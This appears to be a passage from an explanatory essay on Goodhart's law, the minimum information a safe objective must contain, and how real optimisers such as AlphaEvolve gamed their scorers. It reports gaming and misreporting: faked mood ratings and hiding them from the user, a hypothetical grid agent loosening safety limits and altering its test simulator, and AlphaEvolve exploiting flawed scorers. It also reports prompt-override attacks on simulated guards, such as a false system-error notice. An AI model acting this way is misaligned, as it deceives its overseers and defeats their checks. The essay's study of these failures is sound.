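Suppose someone's well-being depends on her hours of sleep, s, according to V = 16s − s², which peaks at eight hours. A researcher who has data only on people who sleep five, six or seven hours finds values of 55, 60 and 63. A straight line fits these well, with a correlation of 0.99 and a gain of 4 points an hour. An optimiser that maximises the line's prediction will prescribe 24 hours of sleep a day, where the predicted value is 131 but the true value is −192. The only sign of trouble in the data was a slight levelling off.

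In the other form, the relationship itself changes at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that underestimate the wind once it exceeds the speed they were built for. Even a perfect fit to readings in moderate winds would be misleading in a gale. Mood ratings may behave similarly. In ordinary lives, a good mood often means that something is going well, but perhaps only a drug can keep someone in the best possible mood all day. A search for the highest average rating would then lead to people who take the drug, whose mood is no longer evidence of anything else.

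More data from ordinary lives would reduce random error, but it wouldn't solve either of these problems. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change in behaviour can be sharp. A user might try a score on a hundred plans, find all the results sensible, and then get a terrible result from the highest-scoring plan out of a trillion.

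Manheim and Garrabrant's classification has no separate category for goods that a score omits, but these omissions often lead to extremal failures. Among ordinary people, those in good health may also see more of their friends, so a health score partly measures friendship. It stops doing so when an optimiser devotes so much of a person's time to health that none is left for friends.

### Acting on the measure

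Selecting people is different from changing their lives. A researcher who picks out the people who receive the most dinner invitations will probably find people with many friends. If the box arranges for someone to receive more invitations, perhaps by signing her up to a list for lonely strangers, she may have no more friends than before. The correlation was real, but friendship caused the invitations, and the box changed only the invitations. A life plan consists of such interventions, so a score based on surveys needs to reflect causes as well as correlations.

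Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several forms of causal failure. In the dinner example, the box acts on an intermediary between the goal and the measure. It could also act on something that affects both the goal and the measure. For example, a teacher who trains students in exam technique raises their marks on two tests, but each test then becomes a worse predictor of the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a program that scores written answers and may learn to reward length, because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

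El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever she has already seen. The score and the true value use the same formula for her satisfaction over 100 rounds, except that the score greatly underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the correlation between score and true value was 0.8. The version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best available version had a true value of 56,539. Because of that one wrong assumption, choosing the highest score lost more than 98% of the possible satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that this simple model is strong evidence about real systems.

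The most direct causal failure occurs when the optimiser controls the measurement itself. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' marks. The faked mood reports on the wisher's phone are another example.

Suppose her phone prompts her for a rating from 0 to 6 five times a day for fifty years, and S is the total of the 91,250 ratings. The maximum is 547,500. A wonderful life with an average rating of 5 scores 456,250. No real life earns a 6 every time, because everyone is sometimes ill or grieving, but a short program that always enters 6 gets the maximum. If the candidate set includes a plan that installs this program, that plan scores higher than every plan in which she gives truthful ratings. An unbounded optimiser will find such a plan, however elaborate. A weaker optimiser may find one too, if that is easier than making her happy.

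A measure closer to what she cares about can still be manipulated. If S uses a brain scan instead of a phone, a drug or an electrode may be the easiest way to raise the score. If S uses her own considered verdict, the plan can raise the score by changing her standards. Simulating her life instead of having her live it doesn't remove the problem, because S still depends on some measurement in the simulation, and the plan can interfere with it. Once a plan controls the measurement, the box can maximise S regardless of how she is.

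Such a plan also scores higher if she never discovers the false reports than if she finds them after a week and deletes the program. The search therefore favours plans that keep her from checking, even though the box has no wish to deceive her. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues similarly that if human control prevents an AI system from scoring highly, optimisation will favour ways of resisting that control.

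Adversarial failures involve other people. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. A plan that pays acquaintances for each visit could likewise get her many short visits. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this category for agents with goals of their own, which a blind optimiser doesn't have. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term more broadly, for an AI model that actively manipulates its score. Its experiments used models too weak to do this, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

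### From harmless to disastrous

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four outcomes by what happens to the true value as the minimum acceptable score rises.

| Outcome | Correlation between S and V among the selected plans | Average true value of the selected plans |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches the maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches the maximum |
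| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Approaches the minimum |

(El-Mhamdi and Hoang had defined the weak and strong forms by correlation alone, as near zero and negative.)

The example of a million plans with bell-curve errors is benign. Among the very top scorers, S tells her little about which plan is better, but all of them are very good. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that this can still be true when V and the error depend on each other. If V has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then the average true value of plans that score above a high threshold m is approximately

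m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half of m, as before. The same fraction applies to moderate and extreme scores, so in this case, if higher scores predict higher V among ordinary plans, they do so among extreme plans too. Requiring V to vary more than the error guarantees that the fraction is positive.

In their example of the strong form, the error has a heavy tail that depends on V. The true value is never negative and averages 1, and the score tends to overrate the worst plans most. In one version, the plans that score above 100 are almost worthless, with an average true value of about 1/10,000. For plans that score above 1,000, the average is about one in a million. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster. When large errors are rarer, only the very worst plans have a reasonable chance of one, so a high score is even stronger evidence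 that the plan is bad.

If true value has no minimum, the result can be even worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, yet the expected true value of the top scorers falls without limit. This happens only because the error has a slightly thicker tail for worse plans, which tests of the score's bias and accuracy at every level of value would not detect.

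### When a proxy survives

Maximising a score can work if its errors are independent of true value and have light enough tails. It can also work with heavy-tailed errors if true value has an even heavier tail. Suppose the chance that a plan's true value exceeds x is 1/x², while the chance that its error exceeds x is 1/x³. Among a million plans, the best true value will be around 1,000 and the largest error around 100, so the top score will usually belong to a plan with high true value. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates approaches 1. A search for scientific discoveries may be like this if a few are enormously more valuable than the rest. It is less clear that some human lives are a thousand times better than a typical good one.

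Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs trained on human judgements to score the answers of language models. They examined the scores of tens of thousands of random and machine-written texts, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. But they hadn't searched all possible texts, and they thought the errors probably did depend on true value. Such dependence would explain why other researchers had found that optimising too hard for such scores made answers worse.

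A ceiling on the score prevents a plan from scoring a million, but it doesn't limit how far the score overrates a terrible plan. If a life of torture has a true value of −1,000 and a doctored questionnaire gives it 10 out of 10, the error is 1,010. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the more general point, which they call speculative, that when the measure has no long tail, the error's tail may reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. A ceiling can also hide real differences, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading program that would stop taking very large gains and losses into account.

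S also needs to include every good that the plan could trade away, with returns that diminish in roughly the right way. The box should choose only from lives similar enough to familiar ones for the score to remain accurate, and none of the available plans should be able to control the measurement. A small set of candidates also helps with heavy tails, since the score in the table above worked well for ten plans and badly for a million.

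Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm in advance that these conditions hold. Measuring the error would require comparing S with V, which nobody can write down. So nobody knows where more optimisation starts to do harm until someone has passed that point. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how hard they optimise, and consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default without one.

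The argument that the breaking point is hard to find is convincing, at least for plans unlike any that people have tried. The claim about the default is weaker. As Maier and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and not knowing the error's tail doesn't prove that it is heavy. They expect the worst because human preferences have many dimensions and a score leaves many of them unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions. That reason applies fully to the wisher, because her life also has many dimensions and the box searches harder than any real system. She can't measure the tail of an error she can't see, but she can try to reduce the number of things her score leaves out.

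## How much would a safe score have to say?

A wisher who wants to leave out as little as possible needs to know roughly how much there is to include. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that even a modest wish depends on nearly everything the wisher values. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy derived a formula for the minimum number of bits a safe score must contain. The result ranges from a few bits to far more than a human brain could hold, depending on the assumptions.

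### The Outcome Pump

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you are in a wheelchair. You own a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you ask for heads and toss a coin, you will see heads, because time resets whenever the coin lands tails. The pump has no mind and can't break the laws of physics. If you ask for something too unlikely, the pump breaks down before it happens.

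You can also give the pump a graded wish, which sets a different chance of a reset for each outcome. Suppose the chance of a reset is 99% after heads and 1% after tails. The odds then change from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The chances you set work as a scoring function, because the pump multiplies each outcome's ordinary probability by the chance that time doesn't reset after it, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

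The pump can't interpret English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. You hold up a photograph of your mother so that it can locate her body, and you make a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. Then the gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air. This outcome scores well because she is now far from the centre of the building.

Suppose you had changed the wish to make a reset almost certain if the building's materials scatter too widely. Your mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. If you forbid falls as well, the walls may crumble until the building has no inside, or a rescue worker may carry out her body after the fire has burned down.

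The pump comes with an Emergency Regret Button, and time almost certainly resets if you press it. This makes it unlikely that you end up pressing the button, either because you are content or because you can't reach it. In the story, a burning beam flattens you as you reach for it, so the button doesn't rule out every outcome that would horrify you.

### Plans that nobody thinks to forbid

The wish sounded safe because a human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building. People don't consider plans they would find appalling, so they don't notice when their wording allows one. Yudkowsky gives the example of some early biologists who thought only of solutions they would have chosen themselves, and so claimed that selection for small groups would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When researchers selected for small groups in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of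 immature females.

Each patch to the wish records one judgement about one event. You would reject a plan to blow up a building with your mother inside because you foresee that she would die, not because your brain contains a ready-made rule against it. A list of forbidden events copies your conclusions without the reasoning that produced them. To cover everything, the list would need an entry for every possible future.

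You could state the reason instead, and ask for your mother to be alive and outside. But you also care whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her and whether she sees her family again. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky asks whether you would give up every copy of a Bach fugue for her life, and whether your answer would change if she had only eighteen months to live. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

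This is a claim about algorithmic complexity, as Yudkowsky stressed in a preface added in 2024. The algorithmic complexity of a person's values is the length of the shortest program that reproduces all their judgements. Yudkowsky accepts that this length is finite, because a brain is finite, but he denies that it is small.

### Are there shorter safe wishes?

The story doesn't fully support such a strong claim. The Bach fugue matters only if some available rescue would destroy it, and someone who can only choose between two ladders can manage with a very short list of values. Yudkowsky classes genies that are neither powerful nor intelligent separately, so the claim is best read as being about strong searches through a wide range of futures. It applies to the box because the box searches through whole lives.

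One reader of the essay pointed out that many mistakes would hardly matter. A genie might wrongly choose a lifespan of 201 years with a 21% risk of a painful death over one of 200 years with a 20% risk. The wisher would mind only slightly, because she values the two nearly equally. She would mind very much if the genie prolonged her life by turning her into a colony of fungus, but that preference is easy to work out. A safe score can therefore leave out the fine detail of a person's values, but it still has to exclude the fungus colony, which she would never think to mention.

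Some safe wishes can be short because something else supplies the detail. "Do what I should wish for" is enough for a genie that already shares your values. Another reader suggested a wish that uses your brain as the scoring program. Time would reset unless you typed a long password, which you would do only if you were satisfied with the outcome. If the password were twenty random letters, the chance of typing it by accident would be about 1 in 2 × 10²⁸. The reader conceded that the pump might rewire your brain so that you hated your mother, but thought a proper rescue was far more likely.

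That seems right for the pump, which favours likely routes to a high score over unlikely ones. It is less reassuring for the box, which picks the highest-scoring steps however strange they are. Ordinary persuasion or threats can also get someone to type a password. Typing the password shows only that she is satisfied at that moment, and she may type it before she discovers what harm the rescue caused.

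### One wrong entry

A score can be right about almost every outcome and still be disastrous to maximise. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) imagines developers who can guarantee that the score S agrees with the true value V on nearly every outcome before they let a machine maximise S. The paper calls S catastrophic if the expected true value falls to the lowest possible level as the machine's power grows, whatever method of optimisation the machine uses.

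Their simplest example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. Sending both trains straight on is worth 0.9, diverting one of them is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and diverting both causes a crash worth 0. Suppose S matches V except that it gives the crash a score of 1. S is correct for three of the four settings, but the machine crashes the trains because that setting has the highest score. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and a score that is wrong for only one of them can still cause a crash.

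Cross and colleagues prove that this is possible in any finite world where V varies and no outcome has a perfect value of 1. If some outcomes are perfect and V takes at least three different values, S must be wrong about every perfect outcome and at least one other. In a continuous world, they show that a catastrophic S can agree with V as closely as you like, over as much of the world as you like short of all of it. They construct such an S by adding a thin spike at the worst outcome.

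Their third model is more encouraging for a drafter who has managed to list every good. S always rewards more of each good, but may trade one against another at the wrong rate. A restaurant's software might be scored on both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The worst possible result depends on the efficient outcomes, where more of one good always means less of another. If V is at least 4 for every efficient outcome, maximising a score of this kind cannot bring V below 4. The woman who divides her day between health and friends is in this position, because even a day spent entirely on one of them is worth 4.

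These theorems prove that catastrophic scores exist, but not that anyone is likely to end up with one. Cross and colleagues accept that the spiked score is unnatural, and that estimating this likelihood would require an account of how scores arise. Marklund and colleagues get further by treating V as random and asking how well a score does on average.

### Counting the bits

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a person has a true value V, between −1 and 1, for every outcome. The machine doesn't know V. She sends it a message, and the score S depends on V only through that message. The machine then learns how her world works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected S. They call S a consequentialist objective because it depends only on outcomes, not on what the machine does to reach them.

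They measure how much S reveals about V by mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about V. A message of fixed length can't convey more bits than it contains, so it must contain at least as many bits as the minimum mutual information.

The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The higher one is the best average V available to a machine that acts without knowing anything about V or the world. A robot controlled by a random neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. For the wisher, this baseline is roughly her life without the box. The lower baseline is the best average V available to a highly capable machine that maximises a goal chosen without any information about V. Such a machine might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. U is this lower average, and s is the standard deviation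 of V around it.

An average V below the safety threshold T counts as catastrophic, and T can lie anywhere from U + s/2 up to the higher baseline. The term can therefore cover small losses as well as large ones. If T equals the higher baseline, the result is catastrophic even when the machine leaves the wisher only slightly worse off than before.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. Its score rewards few outages and good results on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a disastrous blackout. A less competent agent could not have done this. The grid's owners can patch the score once they know about this failure, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

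The last quantity is attainability, a. For each outcome, take the chance that a machine which knows the world could bring it about if it tried, and average this over the worlds the person might be in. The figure for the most attainable outcome is a. Theorem 1 states that if maximising S gives an average V of at least T, then

bits about V in S ≥ (1/a) × D(T, U + s/2)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one with probability p of heads and the other with probability q:

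D(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart.

To see how the formula works, suppose the wisher may turn out to be in any of a million situations, each of which makes a different set of lives possible. The box will find out which situation she is in, but she has to write S before anyone knows. In each set, one life in a thousand is good (V = 1) and the rest are worthless (V = 0), and the good ones follow no pattern. An arbitrary goal would pick a good life one time in a thousand, so U = 0.001. Each life is possible in only one of the million situations, so a is one in a million.

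For T = 0.5, the top-scoring life has to be good at least half the time. Always naming a good life in one set would take about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Being right half the time takes at least

D(0.5, 0.001) = 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 3.98 bits

(The s/2 in the formula is needed only when V can be negative.) What she writes about one set doesn't help with the others, so she needs about 4 bits for each of a million sets. That makes 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the plain text of one novel. English is repetitive, so she would need to write several novels' worth.

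The authors give a far larger example. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. When safe outcomes are very rare, D is approximately T times the number of bits needed to identify one of them. If identifying one takes a terabyte, T is 0.5 and a is one in a million, the minimum is 0.5 × 1 terabyte × 1,000,000 = 500,000 terabytes.

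| Threshold T | Uninformed value U | Attainability a | Minimum information in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits (500 bytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 740,000 bits (92 kilobytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4 million bits (0.5 megabytes) |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 9.8 million bits (1.2 megabytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits (500 megabytes) |
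| 0.5 | 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion | 1 in a million | 4 × 10¹⁸ bits (500,000 terabytes) |

Requiring a good life 99% of the time instead of half the time multiplies the minimum by only about 2.5. Attainability has a much larger effect, and nobody has measured it for a human life.

The formula counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to record one. A detailed recording of someone's life could easily fill a terabyte, but if one outcome in a thousand is safe, 10 bits are enough. The score would need a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as the last row of the table implies. They might be that rare if every possible sequence of pixels counted as an outcome, because almost all such sequences are random noise. A machine with a good world model could already discard most of those. The theorem doesn't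 allow for this help, because it assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which are good.

### Do values follow patterns?

Theorem 1 also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a machine told that a year of migraines is bad would learn nothing about a year and a day of migraines. Nobody's values are like this. If they were, V would have no description shorter than a complete table of outcomes. The theorem therefore assumes an extreme version of Yudkowsky's claim and can't be evidence for it.

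Suppose instead that V is one of a million known formulas, each combining health, friendship and other goods in a different way. Twenty bits would be enough to identify the right one. S could then equal V, and attainability would make no difference.

Real values are probably more complex than a short formula but more regular than a table without patterns. The 24 topics of the WHOQOL-BREF have almost 17 million possible combinations, and a 10-bit correction for each would take about 21 megabytes, though most of the corrections would presumably be zero. If V depends on the wisher's own judgement, her brain sets a rough upper limit on the score's length. A human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, which would hold about 125 terabytes at ten bits each. Half a million terabytes is 4,000 times as much, so a score that simply reproduces her judgements can't be that long.

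Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and partly relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, so learning the value of one reveals the value of the rest, but different groups still have independent values. The formula stays the same except that a now refers to the most attainable group. They argue that the minimum may be just as high as before, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same worlds. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same worlds, the group is no more attainable than any one of them.

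The conclusion depends mostly on this argument. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. If they are all possible in the same worlds, a stays at one in a million and the minimum stays at 4 million bits. If their chances are independent, at least one is possible about 63% of the time, and the minimum falls to 3.98 ÷ 0.63, or about 6 bits.

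The wisher can't get the lower figure just by choosing broad groups, because everything in a group must be equally good. "Mother outside the building" is attainable in most fires, but it includes both the firefighter's rescue and the explosion. The outcomes in "Mother outside, unhurt and calm, with nobody else harmed" are closer to equally good, but harder to achieve. A useful group must be broad enough to be attainable in most situations and narrow enough to contain no disasters. To describe one, she needs to know what she would object to, which was the original difficulty with the pump.

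Another objection is that she needn't write all these bits herself. Books, letters and court judgements contain a great deal about what people want, and a machine can learn from them. The theorem counts such text as part of the message, so learning from it doesn't escape the bound, but a library can easily supply half a megabyte. It would supply much less about what this particular woman wants, though she has many preferences in common with other people. (Whether the language model GPT-4 has shown that values are easier to specify than people once thought, as Barnett asked in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), is a further dispute.)

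*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) examines how many messages a person and a machine must exchange before their estimates of how well a task is going probably agree. If they start with different beliefs, the number of messages Nayebi's method needs grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task, and thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion states. Scott Aaronson had earlier shown that if both start from the same prior beliefs, the number needed doesn't depend on the number of states. Nayebi considers shared priors unrealistic for people and machines. Partly shared beliefs seem more plausible, and they might make many of the messages unnecessary.

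Theorem 1 is most convincing for outcomes that the wisher has never considered and no library describes. Her opinions about migraines generalise easily to longer migraines, but it is much less clear how they generalise to a life spread across several bodies, or to one in which she can edit her own memories. If a strong search leads to lives like these, she may have to judge many of them separately.

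### When a poor score is useful

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a score with very little information in it can help if the machine doesn't optimise it too hard. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Their limited machine starts from a set of courses of action that are equally good as far as an uninformed chooser can tell, and gives each the same probability. It then shifts probability towards those with higher scores:

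new probability ∝ old probability × e^(λS)

Here S is the expected score of a course of action, and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and as λ grows the highest-scoring option increasingly dominates.

The Outcome Pump can follow the same rule. Suppose that without the pump, your mother has a 90% chance of staying inside the building, a 10% chance of a firefighter carrying her 30 metres from its centre, and a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion throwing her 60 metres. The wish is still only for distance from the centre, and the pump multiplies an outcome's weight by a fixed factor for every ten metres.

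| Factor per ten metres | She stays inside | Firefighter | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pump off) | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 98% | 1% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

A very bad description of what you want is likely to save your mother if the factor is 10, but will probably kill her if it is 100. The lower factor works because firefighters get people out of burning buildings much more often than explosions do. Most of what makes the rescue acceptable comes from the ordinary course of events, so the wish doesn't have to specify it.

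Theorem 3 states that for any positive limit on how many bits a score contains about V, some score within that limit does better than the uninformed baseline at some positive λ. This requires only that the starting options have some chance of differing in true value. The proof uses a score of ηV plus random noise, where η is a small positive number. When λ is close to zero, average V rises at a rate of η times the variance of V among the starting options. If η is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the rate is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 per unit of λ. The guaranteed improvement may therefore be tiny. The theorem also doesn't show that every poor score has a useful setting, or how to find one. To find one in the pump example, you would need to know roughly how likely explosions are.

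Developers of language models already do something similar when they keep a model close to its original behaviour during later training, or stop the training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that such limits also restrict how much good a system can do. They also suggest that the person keep correcting S while the machine works, reacting to what it does and answering its questions when it is unsure. The wisher can use neither remedy, because they have only one question and the box has no setting for λ.

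## What has happened when real optimisers were given such scores?

Nobody has built the box from *Asking Precise Questions*, but mathematicians and engineers now use programs that take a user's scoring program and search for an input that scores well. Their scores are far simpler than a score for a life. Technology companies have optimised cruder scores that stand for whether people are satisfied. Neither group has tried to maximise a comprehensive life score, and all their optimisers were much weaker than the box. Their scores still often failed, and the researchers sometimes recorded how they discovered this.

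### A small version of the box

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves computer programs by trial and selection. The user supplies a scoring program and a first attempt at a solution. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and able to write code, writes altered versions of the better attempts. The scoring program grades them, and the best go into the next round.

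Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They mostly used it to evolve programs that search for a solution. Each program had a fixed time to search, such as 100 seconds, and received the score of the best object it found. A single slow call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of trials that each took little computation.

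AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, whereas his team often needed a day or two in fields they didn't know well.

One problem was to choose as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three of them form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but many months of attempts had failed. AlphaEvolve, given some advice about the likely symmetry of the answer, found a set of 112 in a few days. A computer can check all 227,920 triples of points in that set. A set that passes is what the mathematicians wanted, so S and V are the same here and a stronger search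 could only help.

Sometimes the users chose a proxy even though they could have scored the real goal. One problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but it gives a search little guidance because a pair that almost touches scores no better than a pair far apart. Georgiev and colleagues instead used the sum of the squared errors in the distances between the cylinders, a total that is zero only if every pair touches. The search reduced it to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. An unbounded optimiser wouldn't need the smoother score, but real ones often do, and each time users replace a score they may make a mistake.

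### Better than the best possible answer

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Their clearest example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. The problem is to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a graph can contain if it has a given share of all possible lines. Mathematicians already know the answer, a curve made of arches.

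AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. Each became a point on a chart, with its share of lines along the bottom and its share of triangles up the side. The scoring program joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search was set to minimise. But a straight line between two points on an arch passes below the arch. For example, the area under the curve y = √x between 0 and 1 is about 0.67, while the area under the straight line between the same endpoints is 0.5. The search spaced its points to cut off as much area as it could, and its final area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a valid answer.

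The researchers fixed the score by replacing the straight lines with a boundary that always encloses at least the true area, as known inequalities guarantee. Any remaining error could then only make a candidate look worse than it was, and the search converged on the right curve. They had noticed the mistake because they knew the best possible score. Nobody has a theorem about the best possible life, so if a similar flaw gave a plan 9.8 out of 10, nobody could detect it from the score alone.

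Other problems needed similar precautions. One asks for a polygon in which every corner has at least four other corners at the same distance from it. An early scorer allowed a tiny margin of error when comparing distances, and the search put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the scorer counted their distances as equal. A later version divided each polygon's error by the square of its shortest side, so placing two corners a thousandth of a unit apart multiplied the error by a million.

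The "moving sofa" problem asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. A scorer that checks the sofa only at certain moments may miss it passing through a wall in between. Georgiev and colleagues counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this stricter score, AlphaEvolve still came within 0.02% of the known best sofa. For a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

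Researchers gave AlphaEvolve a puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to lay rectangular tiles on a square grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The written instructions asked for a method that works for grids of every size, but the scoring program tested only sizes that are perfect squares, such as 25 and 36. AlphaEvolve produced a method that was optimal for perfect squares and unreliable for other sizes. The language model was given the full instructions, but programs were kept or discarded only on their scores.

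Such failures are much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a 1997 attempt to evolve a controller for the cables that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The search almost immediately found controllers that seemed nearly perfect, even for heavy bombers. They produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and a violent stop was recorded as a gentle one. The engineer became suspicious because he had expected the problem to be hard. Someone who asks a box as smart as a million Einsteins expects it to solve hard problems easily, so a quick answer wouldn't make them suspicious.

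### Fooling a simulated person

The life score for the program-only box has to include a simulation of the wisher. Two of the experiments by Georgiev and colleagues used language models to play people, and both went wrong in a way that matters for her.

In the first, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that guess a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct guess and could spend 10 units to send a simple question to an "oracle", a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. Early programs sent sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones used wording that led the oracle to mention the function, and from then on the search mainly made this trick faster. The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no", which stopped the leak, but the cheap model often answered harder questions wrongly.

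The other experiment was a logic puzzle. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Of the three guards, one always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Opening a door at random wins $70 on average, but carefully built questions guarantee the $110. AlphaEvolve found the correct strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average over the 36 possible arrangements, because the cheap language models that played the guards couldn't follow questions about what they would say if asked something else.

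The search continued, first with reworded questions and then with attempts to override the guards' instructions. The language model's notes included a proposal to "attack the framework of the simulation itself".

| What the program asked | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| The correct question, in its first wording | $83 |
| The same question, worded more clearly | $93 to $94 |
| A plain question, presented as an objective fact-check | $96 |
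| A request to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| A false report of a system error that requires a truthful answer | $103 |
| A false announcement that the guard's usual character is suspended | $110 |

The correct solution to the puzzle scored $83, and the trick scored full marks. If the guards were real and followed the rules, the correct questions would still win $110, but the liar would ignore the announcement and lie.

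A life plan could fail in the same way. Wording that exploits a fault in the simulation of the wisher would raise the plan's score but do nothing for her when she read it. Georgiev and colleagues called these two experiments somewhat artificial, and more capable models would have made better guards. The wisher would need a simulation of herself without such faults, and the box would search for them much harder than AlphaEvolve did.

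### The work of writing the score

On average, Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that would guide the system towards valid solutions. The two findings may be compatible, because Georgiev and colleagues took most of their problems from the literature, where somebody had already stated the goal precisely, whereas many details of a new experiment become clear only once the first results come in.

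*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes the same dependence on the scorer in mathematics. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to look for a rule that measures progress in simplifying certain geometric shapes. They concluded that whether a rule is correct can't be separated from how the scoring function is specified. Their set-up let them detect when an apparently perfect score came from weak tests or a defective scorer. All these users could correct a score and run the search again, but the wisher has only one question and can't.

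Similar tools now cover a wider range of tasks. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a system that improves any text for which a user can write a scoring program, from computer code to drawings. The user can describe the goal in ordinary language instead of providing a first attempt, but still has to supply the score. In one test, the system rewrote a ten-line program for solving visual puzzles into one of more than 300 lines, and accuracy on new puzzles rose from 32.5% to 89.5%. That run cost about $145. Another run, which packed 26 circles into a square and slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published result, cost $3.18.

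The system did better when the scorer also reported what had gone wrong, such as which circles overlapped. With the score alone, it reached only 94% of the best packing. Such reports help the search raise S, but they can't reveal where S differs from V.

Agrawal and colleagues checked some results on separate tests that the search had not optimised for. The puzzle-solving program scored 93.5% on the puzzles used to choose between versions and 89.5% on a separate set. This small drop may have occurred because selection slightly favours versions that scored well by luck, or because the second set was harder. In another task, where the system improved a prompt for competition mathematics, the score was higher on the separate test, at 60.0% against 57.8%.

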